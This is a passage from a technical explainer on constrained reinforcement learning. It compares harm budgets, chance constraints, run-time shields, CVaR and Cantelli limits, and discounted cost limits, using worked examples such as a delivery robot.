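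Even with perfect probabilities, a chance constraint doesn't limit the harm in the worst episodes. In the left-right example, with a budget of 5 and $\delta$ at 10%, the agent could randomize at the start of each episode so that it goes left five times in 90% of episodes and a thousand times in the rest. Its average reward would be 104.5 instead of 5. Going left a million times in those remaining episodes would earn even more and also be allowed. Once an episode has gone over budget, further harm doesn't raise the probability of a violation, so the constraint gives the agent no reason to stop.

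### Putting the remaining budget into the state

An almost-sure budget rules this out, but a policy that depends only on the current state can't make good use of it. In the left-right example, a policy that goes left with any fixed probability $p > 0$ will go left six times in a row with probability $p^6$. The only stationary policy that never exceeds 5 units of damage therefore always goes right and earns nothing. To earn anything within the budget, the agent needs to remember what it has already done.

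Castellano and colleagues prove that the agent only needs to track one number, the remaining budget $K_t$. They add $K_t$ to the state, start it at the full budget and subtract each unit of damage as it occurs. The best policy in the example is to go left while $K_t$ is above zero and right when it reaches zero. No policy that uses the whole history can do better.

The agent can also use its remaining budget to adjust to chance outcomes. In a second version of the example, going left causes damage only 60% of the time. The agent can keep going left until it has done 5 units of damage, which takes 8.3 steps on average. If it went left five times and stopped, it would leave an average of 2 units of its budget unused.

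Having budget left isn't always enough to make an action safe, because the action may lead to a state where more damage is unavoidable. Castellano and colleagues therefore calculate the smallest budget $k^*(s,a)$ with which the agent can safely take action $a$ in state $s$. It satisfies

$$k^*(s,a) = \max_{s'}\Big[\,D(s,a,s') + \min_{a'} k^*(s',a')\Big],$$

where the maximum covers every next state $s'$ that can occur, and $D(s,a,s')$ is 1 if the move to $s'$ can cause damage and 0 otherwise. The agent has to allow for the worst next state but can choose its best action there.

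Suppose the delivery robot might scrape a door frame as it enters a service corridor. If trolleys block the corridor, the robot may need up to two more scrapes to get through. Entering therefore requires a budget of 1 + 2 = 3. With only 2 units left, the robot must not enter, even if the trolleys are there only one day in a thousand.

The robot only has to learn which outcomes are possible, because their probabilities don't matter. Castellano and colleagues prove a bound under which a problem with 100 states and 4 actions needs about 1,430 trials of each action in each state for 95% confidence, if every possible outcome has a probability of at least 1%. If an outcome is too rare to appear in the trials, the calculation omits it and the guarantee fails.

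*Sauté RL* extends the idea to costs of any size and to neural networks. Its name is short for "safety augmented". The method tracks the remaining budget $z_t$, which falls by $c_t$ at each step, and changes the reward to

$$\tilde r_t = \begin{cases} r_t & \text{if } z_t \ge 0,\\ -n & \text{if } z_t < 0,\end{cases}$$

where $n$ is a large penalty. If $n$ were infinite and some policy could still achieve a finite result, the best policy would satisfy the budget in every episode. The constraint has then disappeared into an ordinary reward, so Sootla and colleagues could apply the method to several existing learning algorithms without changing the algorithms themselves.

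In tests on a pendulum that had to swing upright, these modified algorithms stayed within a budget of 30 in every evaluated episode, while the Lagrangian methods and constrained policy optimization exceeded it in some. Sootla and colleagues also trained agents with randomly chosen budgets between 5 and 100. A single policy could work with different budgets because it received the budget as part of its input.

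Without the remaining budget in its input, the agent on the double pendulum became so cautious that it left much of the budget unused and performed considerably worse. Removing this input made little difference on the single pendulum, because every episode started near the same position and had used up a similar amount of the budget by any given step.

The penalty has to be finite in practice, so training only approximates the almost-sure constraint. Raising $n$ from 0 to 100 reduced the number of outlying episodes in the double pendulum, but raising it to 10,000 or more produced new ones, which Sootla and colleagues attribute to numerical problems. In the more complicated Safety Gym tasks, a few episodes still exceeded the budget. The method also doesn't prevent violations during training, because the agent learns about the penalty by incurring it.

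Yu and colleagues use a gentler penalty for tasks that continue without resets. They track how far the accumulated cost exceeds its allowance and penalise the agent whenever this excess grows. The penalty per unit increases with the excess, up to a fixed maximum. Since the excess is part of the state, the penalty can change without changing the reward function, which avoids the problem they found with an adjustable fine. The guarantee is weaker, however, because the agent may still exceed the allowance. With high probability, the total excess grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so the average per step shrinks towards zero.

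### Turning a total into limits on single steps

Tracking the remaining budget also connects totals to the per-step limits of the previous section. Wachi and colleagues show how to convert one into the other. Without discounting, define the limit at step $t$ as whatever the earlier steps have left over:

$$\eta_t = d - \sum_{i=1}^{t-1} c_i.$$

If no cost is negative, then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t \le d \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad c_t \le \eta_t \ \text{ for every } t.$$

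The per-step limits imply the budget because the last one, $c_T \le \eta_T$, means that the last cost fits into what remains of the budget, so the total is at most $d$. The budget also implies the per-step limits. Costs are nonnegative, so the running total never falls. If it ends at or below $d$, it was at or below $d$ at every earlier step, and so each cost fitted into what remained at the time.

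The second half of the argument fails if costs can be negative. With a budget of 5, Credit passes on its total of 2, but its first step has a cost of 10, which exceeds that step's limit of 5. The running total can therefore exceed the budget during an episode and still end within it.

The resulting limits offer much less protection than a fixed cap. With a budget of 10, the limit for the first step is 10, so Spike could have its collision immediately. Early faces limits of 10, 5, 2 and 1, and then 0 for the rest of the episode. Late faces a limit of 10 for seven steps, followed by 9, 8 and 5. The designer can't set these limits in advance because they depend on what the agent has already done. An agent that has caused no harm so far may use its whole budget in one step.

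The conversion also works for expected totals. The average harm at each step must then stay below the average budget remaining at that step. These limits depend on the whole policy, because a different policy leaves a different average budget for later steps.

### Spending the whole budget

A hard budget stops harm from piling up in a few bad episodes, but it can also work as an allowance. Unused budget is lost when the count restarts, so if each unit of harm saves time or earns reward, an agent that maximises reward will use all it can. If every wall scrape saves the delivery robot a few seconds, a budget of 10 leads to ten scrapes per round, although the designer may have meant 10 as a ceiling for difficult days.

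When an agent does the harm it is allowed depends on the reward. In the left-right example, going right ends the episode, so all the damage has to come first. That example alone doesn't show that agents generally prefer early harm, but early harm is attractive whenever the opportunity might disappear. If each step has a 10% chance of ending the round, a robot that postpones a shortcut by five steps has only a 59% chance of still being able to take it. Discounting later rewards also favors early harm.

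Uncertainty about later harm discourages front-loading. A robot that may need two scrapes to get past a row of trolleys has to keep two units in reserve, as the calculation of $k^*$ requires. Front-loading is most likely when the useful harm is available from the start and the agent can predict that it will need little budget later. An agent that has used its whole budget must avoid all further harm, which may leave it very slow or unable to finish its task. The budget doesn't distinguish between Early and Late, so it can't prevent either.

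### Hard budgets and the knapsack problem

Finding an exactly optimal policy is also harder under an almost-sure budget than under an average one. McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, prove this by relating it to the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit. Each step of the episode offers one item. Taking it earns a reward equal to its value and incurs a cost equal to its weight, while skipping it adds neither. The policies that respect the budget then correspond to the selections that fit in the knapsack, so finding the best policy means finding the most valuable selection.

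Suppose the robot passes three shortcuts and has a harm budget of 10. The first earns a reward of 30 and causes 6 units of harm, and the other two each earn 24 and cause 5. The first has the best ratio of reward to harm, but taking it leaves too little of the budget for either of the others. The robot does best by skipping it and taking the other two, for a total reward of 48.

The problem is much simpler with a limit on the average. The robot always takes the first shortcut and takes the second with probability 0.8, so its average cost is 6 + 0.8 × 5 = 10 and its average reward is 49.2. Randomizing lets it use the whole allowance, but its cost is 11 in four rounds out of five. Under a hard budget, randomizing doesn't help, because every action the agent might choose has to be safe, and it can do at least as well by always picking the best one.

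McMahan and Zhu prove that the exact problem is NP-complete even with a single state, two actions, whole-number costs and no randomness, so no known algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time. With two or more budgets, even finding a policy that satisfies them all is NP-hard, and so is finding one with near-optimal reward.

Small changes in a hard budget can also have large effects. If the robot's budget falls from 10 to 9.99, it can no longer take both of the less harmful shortcuts, and its best reward drops from 48 to 30. With an average limit, the reward falls only from 49.2 to about 49.15. For the same reason, designers can't simply replace a hard budget with a tighter limit on the average. McMahan and Zhu show that a limit tight enough to keep every episode within budget can reduce the reward by an arbitrarily large share.

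These results describe the worst case, and many practical problems are easier. With whole-number costs and a budget of 10, the remaining budget has only eleven possible values, so an algorithm can solve the problem with eleven copies of each state. It could need ten million copies if costs have six decimal places. For such cases, McMahan and Zhu give an efficient method that rounds the costs. It earns at least as much reward as the best compliant policy, but may exceed the budget by a small amount that the designer chooses. The designer can instead require strict compliance and accept a weaker guarantee on reward.

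### Checking the budget at run time

Several methods from 2026 check the remaining budget while the agent acts and block actions that would use too much of it. A method that checked only the next cost would intervene too late, as with the car that can no longer stop before the wall. If the car has a budget of 5, it stays within the remaining budget at every step until the collision, which costs 10.

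In *Beyond Hard Constraints*, Brahmanage and Kumar (2026) therefore remove every action whose lowest achievable future cost exceeds the remaining budget. The car's lowest achievable future cost is already 10, so with a budget of 5 the car should never have entered that state. Their method learns future costs from recorded data, which suits tasks where trial and error would be dangerous. One of their applications learns safe navigation in the crowded Singapore Strait from past ship movements.

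In a deterministic environment, subtracting each cost from the budget is enough to keep the total within it. In a random environment, however, the agent may choose a reasonable action and still reach a state that requires more than it has left. Brahmanage and Kumar deal with this by adjusting the budget according to which state the agent reaches. Suppose the agent has 6 units left and takes an action that costs nothing now but leads, with equal probability, to a state where the lowest expected future cost is 2 or to one where it is 6. The average is 4, so the agent has 2 units to spare. It keeps these 2 units in either state, so its new budget is 4 in the first and 8 in the second.

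The budget has gone up after bad luck, although the average of 4 and 8 is still 6. The method therefore guarantees the expected total, not the total in each episode. Adding a budget to the state doesn't by itself make the limit hold in every episode. The ProSh algorithm of Hamel-de le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli also adds a risk budget to the state, and its shield likewise keeps actions safe in expectation.

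Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, apply a budget check during training. They start with a cautious policy that they assume is safe, for example one learned in a simulator. Before each action of the new policy, the method adds the cost so far to a pessimistic forecast of the further cost if the agent takes the action and then switches to the cautious policy. If the sum reaches the budget, the cautious policy takes over. With a budget of 10 and a cost of 6 so far, the agent takes the action if the forecast is 3, but the cautious policy takes over if it is 4.5.

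The forecast includes a penalty for uncertainty, so the agent gains more freedom as its model improves. Wendl and colleagues prove that every policy used during training meets the constraint if the model's margins of error are correct, which they are with high probability. The constraint is on expected discounted cost, so an individual episode can still exceed the budget.

*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports tests of another run-time check over a range of budgets. The average cost per episode stayed within budget in most cases, and most violations occurred when the budget was close to zero. When the budget is that small, even a minor forecasting error can easily exceed it.

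Tomashevskiy limits how quickly the agent can spend. His Constraint Projection Safety Shield divides the remaining budget $R_t$ equally among the remaining steps, so the limit at step $t$ is

$$\tau_t = \frac{R_t}{T-t+1}.$$

The shield lowers this limit further when traffic is dense or changing quickly. If the proposed action would exceed the limit, the shield replaces it with a safer one. This keeps the total within the budget as long as a safe enough alternative always exists and the shield estimates harm correctly.

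In four simulated driving tasks, the shield reduced the average collision rate from 0.0822 to 0.0069. Vehicles often drove closer to others than they did without the shield, so the improvement didn't come simply from keeping a larger distance. But Tomashevskiy compared the shield only with the same driving policy without a shield, so the result doesn't show how much of the benefit came from tracking the budget and how much any reasonable shield would have provided.

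Dividing the budget equally among the remaining steps prevents an agent from using too much of it early. With a budget of 10 over ten steps, and without the adjustment for traffic, the first limit is 1, so the shield blocks Early at the first step. It also blocks Spike, whose collision comes when the limit is 1.67. Late passes because its unused allowance from the first six steps raises its last four limits to 2.5, 3, 4 and 5, and the harm it causes at those steps is 1, 1, 3 and 5. An agent that causes no harm for nine steps has a limit of 10 at the last one, which is enough for a collision with a person.

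## Constraints on the worst fraction of episodes (CVaR)

An almost-sure budget can be impossible to meet. If someone might walk into the delivery robot however carefully it drives, every policy that makes deliveries has some chance of going over budget. An expected budget avoids this problem but lets harmless episodes offset disastrous ones. A limit on CVaR is a compromise that applies only to the worst fraction of episodes, whose average total must stay within the limit.

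### The quantile and the average beyond it

Let $X$ be the total cost of an episode and $\alpha$ the fraction of episodes that counts as the worst, for example 10%. The *value at risk*, or VaR, is the lowest total that no more than this fraction of episodes exceeds:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(X) = \min\{x : \mathbb{P}[X > x] \le \alpha\}.$$

In statistics this is a *quantile*. It marks where the worst episodes begin but, unlike CVaR, doesn't depend on how bad they get. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, calculate CVaR with a formula that Rockafellar and Uryasev published in 2000:

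$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \min_{\eta}\Big\{\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(X-\eta,\,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

Here $\eta$ is a trial threshold, and $\max(X-\eta, 0)$ is the amount by which an episode exceeds it. If exactly a fraction $\alpha$ of episodes exceeds $\eta$, dividing the expected excess by $\alpha$ gives the average excess among those episodes, and adding $\eta$ gives their average total. No other threshold gives a lower sum. A small increase in $\eta$ adds the same amount to the sum but reduces the expected excess divided by $\alpha$ by $\mathbb{P}[X>\eta]/\alpha$ times that amount. Raising $\eta$ therefore lowers the sum only while more than a fraction $\alpha$ of episodes exceeds it, which puts the minimum at the VaR.

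Lottery has a mean total of 10, so at $\alpha = 10\%$, setting $\eta = 0$ gives $0 + 10/0.1 = 100$. At $\alpha = 50\%$ it gives $10/0.5 = 20$, because the worst half contains four harmless episodes for every one with a total of 100. When $\alpha$ is 100%, CVaR is the ordinary mean, here 10. As $\alpha$ approaches 0, CVaR approaches the highest total that can occur. (Papers differ in their notation, and Chow and colleagues write 90% where this section writes 10%.)

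With a limit of 10 on the worst 10% of episodes, the six example policies give these results:

| Policy | VaR at 10% | CVaR at 10% | CVaR at 50% | Limit of 10 on CVaR at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 10 | 10 | 10 | passes |
| Spike | 10 | 10 | 10 | passes |
| Early | 10 | 10 | 10 | passes |
| Late | 10 | 10 | 10 | passes |
| Credit | 2 | 2 | 2 | passes |
| Lottery | 0 | 100 | 20 | fails |

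Lottery's VaR is 0 because exactly 10% of its episodes exceed 0. The CVaR limit rejects Lottery, as the almost-sure budget does.

CVaR depends only on the total, so it ignores timing and is the same for Steady, Spike, Early and Late at any $\alpha$. In *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) instead apply CVaR to the cost of single steps, for systems that run without resets. They note that this version can't distinguish isolated costly periods from clusters of them. If we pool the steps of many episodes, Spike and Lottery both have a cost of 10 in one step out of ten, so the worst 10% of steps averages 10 for both, even though Spike has one collision in every episode and Lottery has ten in a row in one episode out of ten.

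### Averaging within the tail

Suppose the robot's rounds are harmless except for 1%, which each have a total of 100. The worst 10% of rounds contains all of these and nine times as many harmless ones, so its average is $0.1 \times 100 + 0.9 \times 0 = 10$ and the policy passes. A policy with a 0.1% chance of a total of 1,000 also passes, because those rounds make up one hundredth of the worst 10% and $0.01 \times 1{,}000 = 10$.

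More generally, if a fraction $p$ of episodes has a total of $x$ and the others are harmless, then for $p \le \alpha$

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \frac{p\,x}{\alpha}.$$

The product $px$ is the expected total, so for such policies a limit of 10 on the worst 10% is the same as a limit of 1 on the average. This is ten times as strict as a limit of 10 on the average, but it still lets harmless episodes offset disastrous ones, as long as all of them fall within the worst tenth. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) calls a policy "tail-safe" if its CVaR at 10% is within budget, and points out that single episodes may still exceed the budget.

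The constraint removes some of the incentive to gamble. In the left-right example, a limit of 5 on expected damage left the agent indifferent between spreading its damage evenly and concentrating it in a few episodes. A CVaR limit of 5 favours spreading it evenly. The average total damage can't exceed the CVaR, and for $\alpha$ below 100% the two are equal only if every episode has the same total damage. The agent can therefore reach an average reward of 5 only by going left exactly five times in every episode.

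*Risk Aversion and Guided Exploration in Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, 2023) includes another small problem that shows how much this can reduce reward. In each of two steps, the agent can move, which adds 1 to both its reward and its cost, or stay, which adds nothing to either. If the expected total cost is limited to 1.8, the agent can move with probability 0.9 at each step, and 81% of episodes then exceed 1.8. If the same limit applies to the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes, the agent can move twice in at most 8% of episodes. The worst tenth then contains eight totals of 2 for every two totals of 1, which average 1.8. The best average reward falls from 1.8 to 1.08, slightly more than the 1 the agent could earn under an almost-sure budget.

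### Risk that changes during an episode

Suppose the robot's 1% chance of a total of 100 comes from a goods lift that is out of order on 1% of days. The robot finds out only when it reaches the lift. Before it sets off, its policy has a CVaR of 10 and meets the limit. If the lift is out of order, a total of 100 is certain, so the CVaR rises to 100. The policy met the limit at the start because the CVaR averaged this outcome with other rounds that had lower totals.

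New information can also reverse the ranking of two plans. Suppose a robot is equally likely to serve a crowded floor or a quiet one, and $\alpha$ is 50%. Route A causes 10 units of harm on the crowded floor and none on the quiet one. Route B causes either 12 or 0 on the crowded floor and either 2 or 0 on the quiet one, each with probability one half. Before the robot knows its floor, A looks riskier, because the worst half of rounds averages 10 with A and 7 with B. Once it knows, B has the higher CVaR on either floor (12 against 10 on the crowded one, 2 against 0 on the quiet one).

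This is *time inconsistency*, and *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures* (2011) describes the same kind of reversal in general terms. The best plan from tomorrow onwards, as judged tomorrow, may not be part of the best plan as judged today. This blocks dynamic programming, the standard method of solving a decision problem backwards from its last stage.

*Safety-Aware Optimal Control of Stochastic Systems Using Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2018) describes two solutions. One is *precommitment*, in which the agent keeps to the plan that was best at the start. This requires it to judge later decisions at a different risk level. When the lift is broken, the whole remaining episode already belongs to the worst 10%, so the agent should go by the plain average of its possible outcomes. Precommitment can therefore make an agent indifferent to risk after bad luck. In this case, it would be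 indifferent between a certain total of 100 and a 10% chance of 1,000. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (2021) contains a similar case, in which an agent that starts with $\alpha = 0.1$ makes a later decision as if $\alpha$ were 1.

Tracking the risk level in the state doesn't fully solve the problem. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) gives an example in which an agent that started at a risk level of 25%, 50% or 75% reaches the same state with the same tracked level of 50%, but needs a different action in each case, so no policy that depends only on the state and the tracked level can be optimal for all three starting levels.

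### Applying the measure afresh at each step

The other way out is to use a measure that is consistent over time. Simply recalculating the CVaR of the remaining total at each stage isn't enough, as the two routes show and as *Dynamic Capital Requirements for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) also warns. *Nested* CVaR instead applies the measure to the risk evaluations of the next step:

$$\rho_t = c_t + \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big[\rho_{t+1}\big],$$

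where $\rho_t$ is the risk from step $t$ onwards and the CVaR covers the states that may come next. Route A then has a risk of 10 before the robot knows its floor and route B has a risk of 12, so the ranking no longer reverses. Chow and Pavone (2015), in *Stochastic Optimal Control With Dynamic, Time-Consistent Risk Constraints*, show how to solve problems with constraints of this kind by dynamic programming.

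The nested measure is more cautious than ordinary CVaR. *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes its aim as performing well even if bad situations occur at every stage. Suppose the total is 100 if two independent faults happen in successive steps, each with a probability of 10%, and 0 otherwise. Both faults happen with a probability of 1%, so the ordinary CVaR at 10% is 10. For the nested measure, the risk after the first fault is 100, because the second fault makes up the entire worst tenth of what may follow. The first fault likewise makes up the worst tenth of the step before it, so the risk at the start is also 100. It would still be 100 if the total depended on ten such faults in a row, which has a probability of one in ten billion.

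In *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, an agent that uses nested CVaR accepts a guaranteed loss of 4 to avoid an extremely small chance of losing 5.

The nested measure also depends on how randomness is spread over the episode. With the broken lift, a single event decides the total, and the nested risk at the start is 10. The two faults produce the same distribution of totals but a nested risk of 100. *RA-PbRL* (2024) gives a similar example for rewards, in which two policies both have an ordinary CVaR of 0.41 but have nested values of 0.33 and 0.36. This makes a limit hard to choose. A limit of 10 on ordinary CVaR has a plain meaning, whereas *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (2017) acknowledges that the nested number is harder to interpret. The same trade-off arises in fine-tuning language models, where *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (2025) uses nested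 measures and describes them as the more conservative choice.

A nested limit that applies only at the start would still permit the broken-lift policy. To exclude that policy, the limit must hold at every stage, given what the agent knows by then. *Safety-Aware Optimal Control* sets up its constraint this way. But if a broken lift leaves the robot no safe way to continue, no policy that uses the lift can satisfy such a limit.

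### Training against the worst episodes

Chow and colleagues turned the CVaR formula into a training method by making the threshold one of the quantities to learn. The problem becomes

$$\max_{\pi,\,\eta}\ \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] - \lambda\Big(\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\max(X-\eta,0)\big] - d\Big).$$

After each batch of episodes, the algorithm adjusts $\eta$, the multiplier $\lambda$ and the policy. It raises $\eta$ if more than a fraction $\alpha$ of the episodes had a cost above $\eta$, and lowers it if fewer did. It updates $\lambda$ as other Lagrangian methods do, except that it compares the estimated CVaR with the limit $d$. It changes the policy to increase reward minus a penalty of $\lambda/\alpha$ for each unit of an episode's cost above $\eta$.

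Chow and colleagues proved that their algorithms converge to policies that are at least locally optimal. The penalty depends on the running total, so some of these algorithms add the accumulated cost to the agent's state, much as the budget methods add the remaining budget.

Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, also track the accumulated cost, but fix the threshold at the budget and limit the average excess, $\mathbb{E}[\max(X-d,0)]$. They call this a CVaR constraint, although it averages over all episodes, not just a worst fraction, and gives different values. With a budget of 10, Lottery's average excess is $0.1 \times 90 = 9$, while its CVaR at 10% is 100.

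Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021), in *WCSAC*, train a neural network to forecast the distribution of future cost from each state and action. The agent can then learn from stored experience instead of needing complete new episodes for every update. The original version assumes that the distribution is Gaussian, so the CVaR follows from the forecast mean and standard deviation. At $\alpha = 10\%$ it is roughly

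$$\text{mean} + 1.75 \times \text{standard deviation}.$$

For Lottery, with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 30, this gives about 63 instead of the true 100. Yang's dissertation acknowledges that the Gaussian version can underestimate the risk and replaces it with a network that learns the quantiles directly.

*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) measured how large such errors can be. For a simulated walking robot with a limited battery, the probability of exceeding the cost limit estimated from a Gaussian curve was around one in a billion, but the measured rate was about one in 500.

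WCSAC also differs from the method of Chow and colleagues in where it checks the constraint. Yang defines a policy as safe if the CVaR of its future cost stays within the limit at every step, which would exclude the broken-lift policy. In training, however, the algorithm adjusts the fine using the average estimate over stored states, on which states that occur in only 1% of rounds have little influence.

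Later papers extend these methods. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) limits the CVaR of a learned cost distribution, and *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) supplements updates that improve CVaR with updates that improve the quantile. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses the problem that an agent penalised for risk may explore too little to find a policy that is both safe and well rewarded.

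### Few episodes fall in the tail

A batch of 100 episodes provides only ten for estimating the CVaR at 10%, and only one for estimating it at 1%. Tangri and Calliess show that the variance of the estimate, relative to the square of the true value, grows in proportion to $1/(\alpha N)$, where $N$ is the number of episodes. Making $\alpha$ ten times smaller therefore requires ten times as many episodes for the same relative precision.

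The rarest disasters may not appear in testing. If a policy has a 1% chance per episode of causing a total harm of 100, and otherwise causes none, there is a 37% chance that 100 test episodes will include no harm and its measured CVaR will be 0. If the policy instead has a 0.1% chance of causing a total harm of 1,000, the chance of measuring a CVaR of 0 rises to 90%.

Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, use extreme value theory to make better use of the available data. They choose a threshold below the extreme tail, fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the amounts by which losses exceed it, and extrapolate to rarer losses. Raising the threshold can make the fitted distribution describe the tail better, but it leaves less data to fit. If a statistical test rejects the fit, the method instead averages the worst observed losses.

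In tests on hedging against financial losses, the method behaved much like ordinary CVaR training in normal markets and lost less in extreme scenarios. The extrapolation depends on extreme losses following the same pattern as milder ones, which is more plausible for market movements than for a robot that might fail in an entirely new way.

Tangri and Calliess avoid the tail altogether. Their method, Canary, uses Cantelli's inequality, which bounds the probability of exceeding a limit from the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ of the total alone. If $\mu$ is below $d$, then

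$$\mathbb{P}[X \ge d] \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + (d-\mu)^2}.$$

Requiring the right-hand side to be at most $\alpha$ gives the constraint

$$\Big(\frac{1}{\alpha}-1\Big)\sigma^2 \le (d-\mu)^2.$$

Every episode contributes to the mean and the variance, so the CVaR estimate stays stable as $\alpha$ shrinks. This advantage depends on costs being common. If 99% of episodes have no cost, the variance is determined by the costs in the remaining 1%.

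### Quantile, CVaR and Cantelli limits compared

A limit on the quantile, $\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(X) \le d$, is the same as a chance constraint with $\delta = \alpha$. CVaR is never lower than VaR, so any policy that meets a CVaR limit also meets the quantile limit. Tangri and Calliess prove that Cantelli's constraint is stricter still. With a limit of 10, $\alpha$ at 10% and policies that are otherwise harmless, the three compare as follows:

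| Policy | Quantile | CVaR | Cantelli |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of 100 | passes | fails | fails |
| 1% chance of 100 | passes | passes | fails |
| 0.1% chance of 100 | passes | passes | passes |
| 0.1% chance of 1,000 | passes | passes | fails |
| 0.001% chance of 1,000 | passes | passes | passes |

Cantelli's constraint partly closes the loophole of averaging within the tail, because variance depends on the square of the harm. A disaster ten times as large has to be ten times as rare under a CVaR limit, but roughly a hundred times as rare under Cantelli's constraint.

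Jung, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the choice between CVaR and a quantile limit depends on the application. An insurer setting a premium needs to know how large the worst losses are, which CVaR measures. A self-driving car developer wants to guarantee a maximum probability of an accident, which a quantile limit does directly. The quantile limit works if exceeding it is itself the disaster.

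Quantiles, like chance constraints, are awkward to train on because they don't split into contributions from single steps. Jung and colleagues add an approximate correction to the cost of each step so that the corrected costs sum to the quantile, and they model the tail with a Weibull distribution, which is a flexible curve. *Tilted Quantile Gradient Updates for Quantile-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) instead estimates the direction of improvement from sampled episodes and builds the result into a standard training algorithm.

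Tangri and Calliess allowed at most 2% of episodes to exceed the cost limit and trained each method 30 times in each of three environments. Canary met this requirement in 100%, 87% and 87% of runs in the three environments. A method that limits CVaR met it in 0%, 87% and 53%, although its constraint is in theory stricter than the requirement. Canary's conservative behaviour reduced its reward, for example from 0.93 to 0.67 in a task of crossing a frozen lake.

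Tetteh and Fleming found tasks in which none of the stricter constraints they tried was enough. On a simulated navigation task with many hazards, they tested methods that track the remaining budget, adjust the penalty according to the worst recent episodes, or forecast the CVaR from each state. As the penalties increased, the reward fell towards zero, but the worst 10% of episodes stayed at more than five times the budget.

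In locomotion tasks, several methods brought the worst 10% of episodes within budget and kept the reward high. An ordinary limit on expected cost, set at a lower threshold, did the same in single runs. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the worst episodes can be controlled when a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and well rewarded. In one locomotion task, every test episode was safe and typical rewards were high. In a navigation task, only 7% of episodes were safe, although some of the safe ones earned a high reward.

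## Discounting, episode ends and long-run averages

Budgets and CVaR limits treat Early and Late alike because a plain total gives every step the same weight. Much of the theory of reinforcement learning uses a weighted total instead. It multiplies the cost at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, where the *discount factor* $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, so the constraint becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d.$$

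Steps are numbered from 0 here, so the first one has full weight. Both *Online Optimization for Offline Safe* (2025) and *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) use this standard definition.

With $\gamma = 0.8$, the weights of ten steps fall from 1 to 0.13. Early scores $5 + 0.8 \times 3 + 0.64 + 0.512 = 8.55$. Late has the same costs in reverse order and scores $0.262 + 0.210 + 3 \times 0.168 + 5 \times 0.134 = 1.65$. With a limit of 5 on the expected discounted total, the six example policies give these results:

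| Policy | Plain total | Discounted total | Limit of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 10 | 4.46 | passes |
| Spike | 10 | 4.10 | passes |
| Early | 10 | 8.55 | fails |
| Late | 10 | 1.65 | passes |
| Credit | 2 | 8.93 | fails |
| Lottery | mean 10 | mean 4.46 | passes |

Late would still pass if all its costs tripled. Credit fails because its useful act comes at the last step, where it offsets only 1.07 of the 10 units of harm. If the robot cleared the fire exit first and hit the person last, its score would be $-8 + 1.34 = -6.66$.

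### When delay pays

A discounted limit makes late harm cheap, but whether the agent gains by waiting also depends on how it values late rewards. Suppose a harmful act earns a reward $r$ and has a cost $c$ whenever the agent does it. If the designer discounts rewards by $\gamma_r$ and costs by $\gamma_c$, the reward per unit of counted cost at step $t$ is

$$\frac{\gamma_r^t\, r}{\gamma_c^t\, c} = \Big(\frac{\gamma_r}{\gamma_c}\Big)^t\,\frac{r}{c}.$$

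If costs are discounted faster than rewards, the reward per unit of cost grows with time, and the agent does best by saving its harm for the end. If rewards are discounted faster, as when a discounted reward is paired with an undiscounted budget, the agent does best by causing harm early. If the two discount factors are equal, the agent gains nothing from either timing, but it has no reason to avoid delaying the harm, which causes far more of it for the same score.

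### 862 violations within a limit of 25

The gap becomes much larger in long episodes. Take an episode of 1,000 steps in which each step costs 1 if the agent violates a safety rule and 0 otherwise, with $\gamma = 0.99$ and a discounted limit of 25. Suppose the agent is safe for the first $k$ steps and then violates the rule at every remaining step. Its discounted cost is a geometric sum:

$$\sum_{t=k}^{999} 0.99^t = \frac{0.99^k - 0.99^{1000}}{1-0.99} = 100\,\big(0.99^k - 0.99^{1000}\big).$$

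The last term is tiny, about 0.00004, so the agent meets the limit if $0.99^k$ is at most about 0.25. Taking logarithms gives

$$k \ge \frac{\ln 0.25004}{\ln 0.99} \approx 137.9.$$

An agent that is safe for 138 steps can therefore violate the rule at all 862 remaining steps, with a discounted cost of 24.98. An agent that starts with its violations can commit only 28, because the 29th would bring its discounted cost to 25.3. If each violation earns one unit of undiscounted reward, the late policy earns 862 and the early one earns 28. If the designer also discounts the reward by 0.99, the two policies earn 24.98 and 24.53.

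Part of the problem is that 25 is a generous limit for a discounted total. Even an agent that violates the rule at every step scores only 100, so a limit of 25 allows violations in a quarter of all steps if they are evenly spread. *Feasible Actor-Critic* gives a formula for converting a permitted violation rate $\rho$ over $N$ steps into a discounted limit:

$$d = \rho\,\frac{1-\gamma^N}{1-\gamma}.$$

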